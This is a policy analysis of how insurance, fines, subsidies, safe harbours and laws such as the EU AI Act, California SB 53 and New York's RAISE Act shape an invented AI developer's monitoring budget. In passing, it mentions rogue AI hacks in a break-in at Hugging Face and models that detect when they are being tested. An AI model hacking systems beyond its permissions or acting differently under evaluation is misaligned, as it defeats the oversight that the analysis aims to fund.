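| Nothing | $69 million | $69 million |
| $300 million | $62 million | $71 million |
| $1 billion | $43 million | $76 million |
| $2 billion | zero | $82 million |

Insurance cover of $300 million changes the monitoring budget by at most 10%, much less than the uncertainty in the other inputs. Insurance would matter far more if developers could insure most of their losses.

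The right-hand column assumes the loading shrinks in proportion to expected claims. If the insurer instead charged a fixed dollar amount for its expenses and capital, a premium that tracked monitoring would only bring the budget back to $69 million. Real premiums also respond imperfectly to changes in risk. With a 30% loading, insurance will reduce monitoring unless the premium reflects at least 77% of any true fall in risk.

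### How insurers price cyber risk

Real premiums for cyber insurance are far from this ideal. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky et al., 2019) examined the policies, questionnaires and price schedules that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Some insurers charged flat rates. Others set a base price according to the client's revenue or assets, then multiplied it by factors for the industry, the amount of cover, past claims and sometimes the quality of security. Several insurers admitted that they had little data of their own and had used competitors' prices or other kinds of insurance as a guide.

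Under such a schedule, a premium can rise simply because the client has grown. A developer whose revenue grew as fast as Anthropic's might pay several times what it paid a year earlier, even if the insurer thought the developer's chance of an incident hadn't changed.

Discounts for good security may also be too small to pay for it. If a firm's premium is $60,000 a year and a better security rating would reduce it by 15%, the firm would save $9,000 a year, which is too little on its own to justify buying a $100,000 monitoring service. The service would have to pay for itself mainly by preventing losses that insurance doesn't cover.

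Ransomware then exposed how little insurers had known. Fitch Ratings reported that claims and related legal costs took 73% of premiums on American standalone cyber policies in 2020, up from an average of 42% over the previous five years. The broker Marsh found that its American clients were paying 130% more at the end of 2021 than a year earlier. Insurers also reduced the amounts they would cover and began to require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), software that monitors each computer for intruders, and backups that an attacker can't reach.

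Insurers sometimes checked those controls only after a claim, as Shavell's analysis would suggest. In 2022, after a ransomware attack on an electronics manufacturer, Travelers asked a court to cancel the company's policy. The manufacturer had said it used multi-factor authentication, but Travelers alleged that it had done so only on its firewall. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy. The threat of losing coverage can keep clients careful all year, but only if they expect the insurer to investigate.

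Prices had started to fall by 2023, and Marsh's figures showed them still falling in 2025. The decline may not last, since the cyber insurer Coalition warned in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks could increase claims and premiums (Underhill, 2026). CSIS cites an estimate by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use by attackers fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. Such a rapid change makes last year's claims a poor guide to next year's.

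### Whether the insurers' controls reduced losses

Claims fell to less than half of premiums in 2022. Price increases and changes in coverage would have caused this fall even without the new controls, so insurers can't use it as proof that the controls worked. If prices double and claims stay the same, a claims-to-premiums ratio of 73% drops to about 37%. Higher deductibles and lower limits reduce the ratio further, because clients pay for more of each incident themselves.

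The number of attacks varied too. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, found that ransom payments fell in 2022 and then passed $1 billion in 2023. Insured firms still had their controls in 2023, so part of the 2022 fall was probably due more to changes in what the criminals did than to those controls.

Comparisons between firms are better evidence. In 2023 Marsh McLennan matched its clients' security questionnaires with their claims. Firms that had hardened their systems, for example by removing software and permissions they didn't need, were less than a fifth as likely to have an incident as those that hadn't. Multi-factor authentication helped noticeably only when a firm used it for every important login. The firms with stronger controls may also have been better run in general, and Marsh earns money by selling insurance and security advice. Even so, some controls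 probably prevent losses when firms apply them thoroughly.

That doesn't establish that insurers caused firms to apply them. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, in a 2025 study that CSIS discusses, conclude that cyber insurance largely failed as a regulator. Insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, asked shallow questions and held firms to their answers inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance further attacks.

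The events of 2021 and 2022 fit this account fairly well. Insurers became strict when they were losing money, and prices started to fall again within about two years. A forecaster might therefore expect insurers of AI developers to demand more monitoring after a run of large claims, but shouldn't assume the demand will last once competition returns.

### Insurers' retreat from AI

Many businesses have policies for cyberattacks, professional mistakes or general liability that don't mention AI, so a claim for AI losses may succeed. Insurers call this silent cover, and Trout and colleagues think it accounts for most of insurers' exposure to advanced AI. Nobody has priced it, so careful clients pay the same as careless ones. This weakens the incentive to take care, as it does for the invented developer whose insurer can't see its monitoring.

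Silent cover also hides AI losses, so a forecaster can't total them by adding up the claims that insurers label as AI. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk in Allianz's annual survey, yet AI isn't among the top 20 causes of insurance claims. Allianz explains that many AI losses are recorded under cyber, product liability or directors' liability, and that most insurers aren't set up to track them. In *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, Hinton (2026) describes four AI scenarios from the insurer AXA XL, ranging from a deepfake payment fraud to an outage at a major provider, each of which would involve different policies.

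By late 2025 insurers were preparing exclusions. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, had drawn up three optional clauses for use from January 2026, and Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, sets out what each removes from general liability policies:

- The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI.
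- A narrower one excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- Another excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers products and completed work.

According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers had filed for AI exclusions by the summer of 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation alone could remove cover. In July ISO's parent company confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, and most clients hadn't checked whether their policies had one.

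A filing allows an insurer to exclude AI claims but doesn't require it to. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Alana McMullin, a lawyer whom Jergler quotes, thinks the filings are a prelude to wider use. Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI are overblown or baseless, according to CSIS. Insurers already pay some AI claims under ordinary policies, and the scholars expect a separate market to develop as it did for cyber risk. The exclusions are consistent with this, because insurers also excluded cyber losses from ordinary policies before they sold cyber insurance widely. But the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, so a forecast of next year's spending on monitoring can't rely on a mature market for AI insurance.

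Exclusions affect deployers more directly than developers. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, apart from some protection against intellectual property claims. A deployer whose insurer excludes AI therefore bears most of a large loss itself. It may respond by checking its AI system more carefully, but spending on those checks wouldn't appear in the developer's budget. It could also demand better terms from the developer. If the invented developer had to accept another $500 million of its customers' losses per incident, its best budget would rise from $69 million to $80 million.

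### New policies and the first loss data

A few insurers have started to sell cover that names AI explicitly. CSIS describes several kinds:

- **Performance cover.** Munich Re agrees on an accuracy or error rate with the client and pays if the AI system does worse.
- **Cover for mistakes.** Armilla AI insures clients for up to $25 million against losses such as hallucinations and breaches of regulations.
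- **Cover tied to audits.** The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) insures AI agents for up to $50 million, on condition that they meet its safety standard. Outside evaluators test them every quarter.

The AIUC policy comes closest to a premium that tracks monitoring, but it uses a pass-or-fail audit instead of a sliding price. Suppose passing requires $5 million of monitoring a year, and the cover is worth $2 million a year to the client beyond its premium. A client that already spends $4 million will add the last million. One that spends $1 million will go without the policy, and one that spends $8 million has no reason to change its spending. An audit condition therefore has its largest effect on firms just below the standard.

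The quarterly tests also address a weakness of checking only at the time of sale, which is that a developer could pass in January and reduce its monitoring in February.

Insurers have very little data for pricing these policies. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) draws on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits to show where the first losses are falling. Deployers barely appear in the study. They may have few losses, their losses may be hidden in other claims, or victims may so far have preferred to sue developers. An insurer that took these data as evidence that deployers are safe might therefore be badly wrong.

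To turn a count of 249 lawsuits into a yearly probability, an insurer would need to know how many companies could have been sued and for how long. It would also have to allow for growth. CSIS reports that the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 137% between 2024 and 2025. The 2024 total was therefore only 42% of the total a year later.

The size of a claim is just as hard to predict. False answers from Air Canada's chatbot led to a loss of 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion. Among 100 claims, one settlement of that size would add $15 million to the average. An insurer whose records happened to omit it would set a much lower price.

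Trout and colleagues propose basing policy prices partly on tests instead of past claims, much as cyber insurers can hire people to attack a client's network. They argue that claims data will always be out of date, because the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, agents can complete tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy. Test scores are more current, but insurers still have to guess what losses a score implies, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

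### Cover for the leading developers

Insurers offer the largest AI developers little cover compared with their possible losses. A 2025 Financial Times report, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, says OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Another person familiar with the policy told the newspaper the figure was much lower. Even the higher figure is only a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement.

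Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Anthropic also warned in the filing that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe, Nolan reports.

A risk warning in an IPO filing is weak evidence on its own, but insurers' behaviour supports this one. Natural disasters have recently cost insurers worldwide a little over $100 billion a year, spread over many events. A single AI accident that did $500 billion of harm would exceed several years of such losses. The warning is about how much harm such an accident could do, and it doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks one is.

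Anthropic's filing also mentions rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, according to Sellers. This insurance covers managers against claims over how they run the company, including claims by shareholders. It usually costs more once a company goes public, because many more shareholders can then sue. A forecaster shouldn't read the increase as insurers' judgement of Anthropic's safety.

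OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. A captive can help a developer set money aside, but the developer still bears the loss unless the captive buys cover from outside insurers. Without that cover, a captive creates little moral hazard and adds no outside supervision.

### The case for compulsory insurance

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025) examines when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. It starts with the reasons a firm takes too little care even when courts work properly, such as assets too small to pay for the harm, a race for market share, overconfident founders and the expectation of a government rescue. Insurance adds moral hazard, which reduces care further. But insurers can also charge by risk, inspect clients, refuse cover, pay for safety research or lobby for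 stricter rules. Insurance makes the public safer only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

According to the article, insurance is likely to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than a firm's customers. Customers already push firms to make products safe for them, so insurers have less to add there. Firms face no such pressure over rare disasters that harm outsiders, and managers who have never seen one may not take the risk seriously.

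The article favours a narrow mandate that would require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, but not against routine losses. The law would encourage them to use one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers, and would rule out pure captives. The article considers a "broad, shallow and permissive" mandate worse.

Several arguments favour a single insurer. Competing insurers may underprice risk to win clients, as they did in cyber insurance. They also have little reason to pay for research that helps their rivals' clients, whereas a sole insurer would keep more of the benefit. If the developers owned the insurer as a mutual, each would also pay for the others' accidents, which would give it a reason to insist that they monitor their systems. The danger is that the developers agree to go easy on one another, since each would be voting on rules that apply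 to itself.

Insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof developer won't choose to buy cover for harm it could never pay for. The article cites some evidence that compulsion can work, from research on oil and gas drilling in which required cover improved environmental outcomes. But drilling accidents are far more common than AI catastrophes, so insurers and researchers had a record to learn from.

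Premiums alone might not be enough to make a developer spend on monitoring. In the earlier example, a developer with $100 billion in assets spent nothing to prevent a possible $500 billion accident, because the first dollar would have saved it only 50 cents. The best amount for society was $12 million a year. If the law required $50 billion of cover at a premium that tracked monitoring exactly, the developer would have $150 billion at stake. The first dollar would save 75 cents, so it would still spend nothing. The cover would have to exceed $100 billion before the premium led the developer to spend anything.

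No insurer offers anything close to that. Trout and colleagues think cover "in the billions" is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. CSIS reports that they also outline a layered scheme for catastrophes, with about $500 million of private cover, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions, and a government guarantee above that. With limits of this size, a mandate would have to work mainly through the conditions insurers attach to cover. An insurer could refuse to cover the developer in the example unless it spent the $12 million, and the developer couldn't legally operate without cover.

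*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also suggests that insurers work with model developers to track how policyholders use AI and whether their safeguards work. This would add to the developer's monitoring, but insurers or deployers might pay for it, so a forecaster would have to decide whether to count the full cost or only what the developer pays.

Many of the people making these arguments would benefit if policymakers accepted them. Cristian Trout, who wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and led *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance. AIUC didn't fund the first paper, and the proposed mutual would take the largest risks away from commercial insurers, so the paper doesn't simply promote AIUC's business. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also has co-authors who work for the insurers QBE and Generali, and for Aon, which reportedly arranged OpenAI's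 cover. Others work for Anthropic and OpenAI, which could gain from a government guarantee. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verification of AI systems, sponsored the CSIS paper, which recommends that scheme.

These interests are a reason to give more weight to the points that sceptics also accept, though they don't make the arguments wrong. Schwarcz and Wolff, for instance, doubt that insurers will regulate AI well but agree with the industry that insurers need much better data on incidents.

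### What a forecaster can infer

A premium gives a rough upper limit on the insurer's estimate of the risk. If the invented developer pays $17.4 million for its $300 million of cover, the insurer presumably thinks the yearly chance of a full claim is at most 17.4/300, or 5.8%. With a loading of 30%, its estimate would be 4.5%. With a loading of 100% it would be 2.9%, and with a loading of eight times expected claims, as in the example of the shared model, it would be 0.6%. A forecaster who knows the premium but not the loading can therefore be left with a very wide range of estimates. The upper limit doesn't hold if the insurer has underpriced the policy to win business.

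The estimate also includes only losses the policy covers. The premium for the first $300 million does not indicate whether an incident would cost the developer $500 million or $5 billion, and it leaves out harm for which nobody can hold the developer liable.

**A discount** can be more useful, because it contains information on the effectiveness of spending. Suppose the premium is $19.5 million if the developer spends $60 million on monitoring and $17.33 million if it spends $70 million. With β = 1 and a proportional loading, the ratio of the premiums equals the ratio of the remaining probabilities:

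19.5 / 17.33 = (1 + 70α) / (1 + 60α)

This gives α = 0.05. The forecaster doesn't need to know the loading, since it cancels out.

The estimate of α is sensitive to small errors in the discount. If the discount were $2 million instead of $2.17 million, α would be 0.036, and if it were $2.5 million, α would be 0.125. The best budget varies much less, because the premiums also indicate how much risk remains near the developer's present spending. With a 30% loading, those two values of α imply budgets of $66 million and $74 million. A quote for two levels of monitoring could therefore improve the forecast considerably, provided that the insurer based the discount on risk and didn't choose it to attract clients.

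An exclusion usually means that the insurer can't price a risk or fears that it will strike many clients at once. It doesn't show that the insurer thinks the risk is high. For a forecast, it matters more that the client then has to bear the loss. If the invented developer had $300 million of silent cover and lost it, its best budget would go back up from $62 million to $69 million.

**A refusal to insure** is more informative when the forecaster knows which amounts the insurer refused. An insurer that will sell $50 million of cover but not $500 million probably lacks the capital or fears a concentration of losses. An insurer that won't sell even $1 million may be unable to estimate the probability of a claim, or may expect one. Refusals by several insurers that cover the developer's rivals on similar terms are better evidence of a problem at that developer, perhaps including weak monitoring.

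A forecaster should also check who sold the policy. If a developer buys insurance from a captive insurer, meaning one it owns, it can set the premium for tax or accounting reasons as well as for risk, so the premium isn't an outsider's estimate of that risk.

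## Estimating the effect of policies

A policy can affect a developer's monitoring budget by changing one of the quantities the developer uses to set it. Fines and liability raise the private loss, as do disclosure rules, which make it easier for victims and regulators to hold the developer to account. A subsidy lowers the price of monitoring. A mandate sets a minimum without changing any of these quantities.

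### The invented developer under each policy

The table applies one policy at a time to the invented developer, with α = 0.05 per $ million and β = 1 as before. All amounts are illustrative.

| Policy | What changes | Best budget | Remaining yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $69 million | 4.5% |
| Fine of 3% of revenue ($600 million) after every incident | Private loss rises to $2.6 billion | $82 million | 3.9% |
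| The same fine after half of incidents | Private loss averages $2.3 billion | $76 million | 4.2% |
| Disclosure that doubles strangers' chance of winning damages | Private loss rises to $2.15 billion | $73 million | 4.3% |
| Subsidy of 25% | A dollar of monitoring costs 75 cents | $83 million | 3.9% |
| Liability for all external loss | Private loss rises to $8 billion | $159 million | 2.2% |
| Minimum of $100 million | The developer can't spend less | $100 million | 3.3% |
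| Shield that removes $500 million of damages | Private loss falls to $1.5 billion | $57 million | 5.2% |

In the disclosure row, the developer already counted about $150 million in expected damages from strangers' lawsuits, so doubling the strangers' chance of winning adds another $150 million.

If the government pays a share *s* of the monitoring bill, the best budget is

*z*∗ = [√(α*vL* / (1 − *s*)) − 1] / α

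A 25% subsidy therefore has the same effect as raising the private loss by a third. It costs taxpayers $21 million a year but adds $14 million of monitoring, because most of the money pays for work the developer would have done anyway. Subsidising only the spending above $69 million would give the same incentive for about $3.5 million, but the government would have to know how much the developer would have spent without a subsidy.

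The changes in the table are more useful to a forecaster than the levels. The developer's estimated current spending is about $100 million, not $69 million, so a $100 million minimum probably wouldn't raise next year's budget, but it would keep the budget from falling below that amount later. The table's estimates hold only if the policy applies to the developer itself. In Tsoy's model, fines on deployers didn't change the developer's budget, and in Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak standard for deployers could reduce it.

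### Why fines move spending less than proportionally

The $600 million fine raises the private loss by 30% but the budget by only 18%, because the best budget grows roughly with the square root of the loss. The fine after every incident would have to be $1.6 billion, or 8% of revenue, to raise the budget to $100 million, and $6 billion, or 30% of revenue, to raise it to the social optimum. The developer's $2 billion private loss already includes $200 million of fines. If the $600 million fine replaced these instead of adding to them, its effect would be even smaller, and the best budget would be $78 million.

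A fine can achieve more if the developer can avoid it by meeting a clear standard. Suppose a regulator sets a standard equivalent to $100 million of monitoring, and imposes the $600 million fine only if a developer falls short of the standard and has an incident. Meeting the standard costs the developer $167 million a year in spending and expected losses. Falling short costs at least $184 million, because the developer then risks the fine. The developer would comply with any standard up to about $131 million, or up to $111 million if it expected to escape the fine half the time. Shavell's judgment-proof firms took more care under negligence than under strict liability for the same reason.

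This result holds only if the regulator can tell whether a developer has met the standard. If the developer thought it might be fined even after spending $100 million, its incentive would move back towards the one in the table.

### Why a minimum can buy box-ticking

A developer that has to raise its monitoring budget from $69 million to $100 million could relabel $31 million of existing engineering work as monitoring, which would cost nothing and leave the yearly probability of an incident at 4.5%. Work that keeps the service running is an obvious candidate for relabelling, because it already overlaps with monitoring under NIST's definition. If the developer did spend an extra $31 million, it would prefer real monitoring, which would lower its expected private loss by $23 million and so have a net cost of $8 million a year.

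The temptation grows with the minimum. If the law required $159 million, relabelling would save the developer $45 million a year.

Rules that require specific activities have a similar weakness. A developer that must run twelve evaluations a year can choose the twelve cheapest, and if finding faults adds to its legal liability, it may also choose tests it expects to pass. A regulator could instead plant simulated attacks in the developer's traffic and require the developer to catch, say, three quarters of them. The developer couldn't pass by relabelling, but it might still tune its filters to the kinds of attack the regulator tends to plant.

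AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can be updated. A list of required checks could well be out of date within a year. But transparency affects spending only by changing the developer's private loss, and in the table even doubling the strangers' chances in court adds only $3 million to the budget.

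### When the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk

A Pigouvian tax, which charges a developer for all the harm it causes, should in theory lead the developer to the social optimum. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) explains why such a tax can fail for AI.

In their model, one developer decides how widely to release an AI system whose harm nobody yet knows. In the first period it can sell to everyone or to a limited group, which they call beta testing. In the second period it either releases the system to everyone or withdraws it, using whatever the first period revealed. Let *b* be the net benefit to one user, *N* the number of households, and *h* the harm that one more user is expected to do to each household. The developer also suffers from that harm, χ times as much as a household does. Society gains from a release if

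*b* ≥ (*N* + χ) × *h*

but the developer counts only χ × *h*. It will therefore release some systems that society would rather it tested or withdrew.

**A tax after the harm** equal to what households suffered corrects this if the developer and the regulator agree about *h*. It fails if the developer is more optimistic than the regulator, because the developer then expects a smaller bill. Suppose courts make the invented developer pay the full $8 billion per incident, but it believes its unmonitored risk is 5% a year rather than 20%. Its expected loss is then $400 million, the same as before the courts acted, so it still spends $69 million.

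**A tax before the harm**, based on the regulator's own estimate, avoids that problem but gives developers a reason to misrepresent their beliefs. The correct tax is higher for optimistic developers because they worry less about their own exposure. Suppose the regulator expects each user to cause $10 of harm to households and $2 to the developer, while the developer expects only 50 cents of harm to itself. The second-period tax should be $10 plus the $1.50 difference, or $11.50 per user. If the developer pretended to share the regulator's view, it would pay only $10. The regulator can't observe beliefs, so it can't tell whether a developer is worried or just pretending to be.

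The regulator could charge every developer the same rate, but that rate would be right only for an average developer. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a uniform tax generally leads to the wrong amount of testing in the first period of their model.

A separate failure arises because a developer may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles study this by assuming that a developer never owes more in tax than it earns in sales. An earlier version of their paper (2023) notes that developers ignore damage above the cap on their liability. A tax charged before the harm occurs works better, though in the newer version it still leads to the wrong amount of testing in the first period.

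### What limited release plus approval achieves

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend controlling the number of users directly. The regulator allows full release if the uncertainty about harm is low. Otherwise, it limits release to a test group in the first period, then uses the results to decide whether to approve the system for everyone or order its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know an optimistic developer's private beliefs, because the developer will sell as much as the limit allows regardless. The policy also works when the developer can't pay for all the harm, because it doesn't depend on payment.

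The best size for the test balances what the regulator may learn against the harm the test may do. Suppose there are 100 million households, and a test on 10 million users would certainly reveal the harm. Suppose also that the chance of learning from a smaller test is the square root of its share of that 10 million. Let Λ be the expected benefit of the information per household, divided by the expected net harm of the test per user. By the paper's formula, the best test size is then

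10 million × (½ × Λ × 100/10)²

If Λ is 0.1 for society, the best test has 2.5 million users and a 50% chance of revealing the harm. A developer that ignores most of the harm has a higher Λ, and at 0.16 it would want a test with 6.4 million users.

Some companies already limit releases voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which was partly meant to produce information about the model's risks.

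The claim that the policy reaches the social optimum depends on what the model leaves out. In the 2024 revision of the earlier version, the developer also chose how innovative to make its system, and limited release plus approval didn't guarantee an efficient result. The newer model fixes the level of innovation. It also has only one developer, which can't fall behind a rival during the test. Finally, all outcomes are evaluated using society's beliefs. A regulator that was far too pessimistic would withdraw useful systems.

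Under this policy, a developer has to monitor its limited release to produce the evidence it needs for approval. Losing one week of sales would cost the hypothetical developer about $385 million in revenue, several times its yearly monitoring budget. But the theoretical model ends after the second decision, while real AI systems keep changing as developers retrain them and give them new tools. Approval would give developers a reason to keep monitoring only if it expired or the regulator could withdraw it.

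### What breach-notification laws achieved

Cybersecurity offers some evidence on how disclosure rules work. American states adopted laws requiring firms to tell people when a breach may have exposed their data. Because the states did so at different times, researchers can compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, made this comparison with reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. In a 2008 draft, with data only up to 2006, Romanosky and colleagues had found no statistically significant effect. So a forecaster shouldn't expect to see the effect of an AI reporting law in its first year or two, especially with so few developers to compare.

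The effect of a breach notification law seems to depend on its provisions. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* summarises research by the legal scholar Aniket Kesari, who compared provisions using identity-theft reports since 2000. Basic notification laws and a right for victims to sue had small effects. Requiring firms to also notify a state regulator reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%. Laws that did not exempt low-risk breaches were associated with a 4% increase, perhaps because people who receive many trivial warnings stop reading them.

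Breach-notification laws can reduce identity theft without making firms spend more on security, because consumers who receive a warning can freeze their credit. In 2019, Raviv Murciano-Goroff looked at firms' behaviour more directly by checking how up to date their web-server software was. Firms covered by the laws used slightly newer software, so the laws probably increased investment, but only modestly. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the laws' effectiveness "far from settled" and says they are supposed to work mainly by making firms fear for their reputation and sales.

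These results suggest that if a reporting law reduced the hypothetical developer's remaining risk by 6.1%, entirely through monitoring, the developer would have to spend roughly $6 million more a year. A 10% reduction would require roughly $10 million more. Both estimates are probably too high, because people who learn of an AI incident can often protect themselves too.

### Safe harbours for firms that follow a standard

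A safe harbour reduces the liability of firms that follow a recognised standard. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a firm whose security programme reasonably conforms to a framework such as NIST's can use that as a defence when victims of a breach sue. Utah passed a similar law in 2021, and Connecticut protects such firms from punitive damages. Good measurements of whether these laws raised security spending are hard to find.

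The Gordon–Loeb formula shows how a safe harbour could affect spending. Suppose the invented developer escapes $500 million of damages per incident if it meets a standard. It would meet one that cost up to about $114 million a year. But a developer that has met the standard loses less in each incident, so it has no reason to do more than the standard requires.

A lax standard reduces spending on monitoring. If $50 million of monitoring were enough to qualify, the developer would qualify automatically and its best budget would fall from $69 million to $57 million. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the standard is stricter than what the developer already does.

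Standards that reward one tool can also divert attention from other dangers. Many notification laws exempt encrypted data, so a hospital that encrypts its records may not have to tell patients about a breach. In 2011 Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found no evidence that hospitals with encryption had fewer publicised data losses, and found that losses from internal fraud and missing equipment increased. Staff may have been less careful because they trusted the encryption, although hospitals that adopted it may have differed in other ways.

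A safe harbour can also reward steady effort. Since 2021, American health regulators setting a penalty have had to consider whether the firm had recognised security practices in place for the previous 12 months. A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason to keep monitoring all year, because they couldn't qualify by improving their practices just after an incident.

### What the law requires in December 2026

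**The EU's AI Act** has the largest penalties. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate the models and protect them against theft, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. One way to meet these duties is to follow the European Commission's voluntary code of practice, which includes monitoring after release and the reporting deadlines described earlier. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

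For the invented developer, a 3% fine is the $600 million in the table. But the Commission can impose it only if a provider has broken the Act intentionally or through negligence, so the incentive is closer to the example with a standard than to a fine after every incident. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is uncertain how far it covers systems that a developer uses only internally.

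The Act's most explicit monitoring duty requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many of the companies that must comply will be deployers building on another company's model, so much of this spending won't appear in developers' budgets.

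Guerreiro and colleagues think Europe's policy is close to the one they recommend, and cite the EU AI Act's provisions on regulatory sandboxes and real-world testing. The policy for the leading models is less similar, because sandboxes are voluntary and a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

**The revised EU Product Liability Directive** treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and the directive covers products that go on the market after that date. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Courts can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to hand over relevant evidence, or if the technology makes the defect excessively difficult to prove.

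The directive also covers defects that arise after sale while the manufacturer still controls the product, for instance through updates. A developer that runs its model on its own servers keeps that control for as long as it offers the service, so the directive gives it a reason to keep looking for faults. But claims are limited to death, injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data. Only individuals can bring them, so Hugging Face couldn't have used the directive against OpenAI. The Commission has abandoned a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by careless use of AI.

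If the directive let consumers recover another $300 million per incident from the hypothetical developer, the developer's best monitoring budget would rise from $69 million to $76 million.

*California SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*. The law firm ZwillGen puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. Lawmakers had reduced this from $10 million and had limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California Assembly analysis.

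A penalty of $1 million after every incident would raise the hypothetical developer's best budget by only about $22,000 a year, so the law must work mainly through publicity, whistleblower protections and developers' wish to be seen to comply. The law's definitions were too narrow to cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers that gap a mistake.

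California may soon go further. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). On November 18, the state announced its next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Until the agencies adopt rules, a forecaster can only estimate the probability that they will and the likely date.

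The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it threatens death or serious injury. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarise, normally every three months, any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Victims can't sue under the Act, but they keep any rights they have under other laws.

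New York also penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise little. A promise of "appropriate monitoring", for example, is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to check 10% of traffic.

New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI unit on November 17, and another office has opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

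Congress could override some of these state laws. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). In exchange, it would require the leading developers to be audited twice a year (Tech Times, 2026, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*). Senate negotiators have worked on a draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither draft had become law by mid-November, when California and New York were still extending their own systems.

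Suspending the state AI laws would barely change the formula's result because their penalties are so small. The result would change much more if Congress also limited ordinary lawsuits, such as California's public nuisance case against OpenAI. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a shield that would protect developers from some claims if they published details of how their models work. If such a shield removed all $500 million of the hypothetical developer's damages, the developer's best budget would fall to $57 million.

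The audits could raise spending directly. If each audit took four person-years, the invented developer would need eight person-years annually instead of the four in its present budget. That would add about $5 million at the usual rate.

### Which rules reach monitoring after release

A rule that applies only when a developer releases a new model may raise spending on testing and leave monitoring unchanged. It might even reduce monitoring if the same staff do both jobs.

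| Rule | Testing before release | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each new model (California, New York) | Yes | No |
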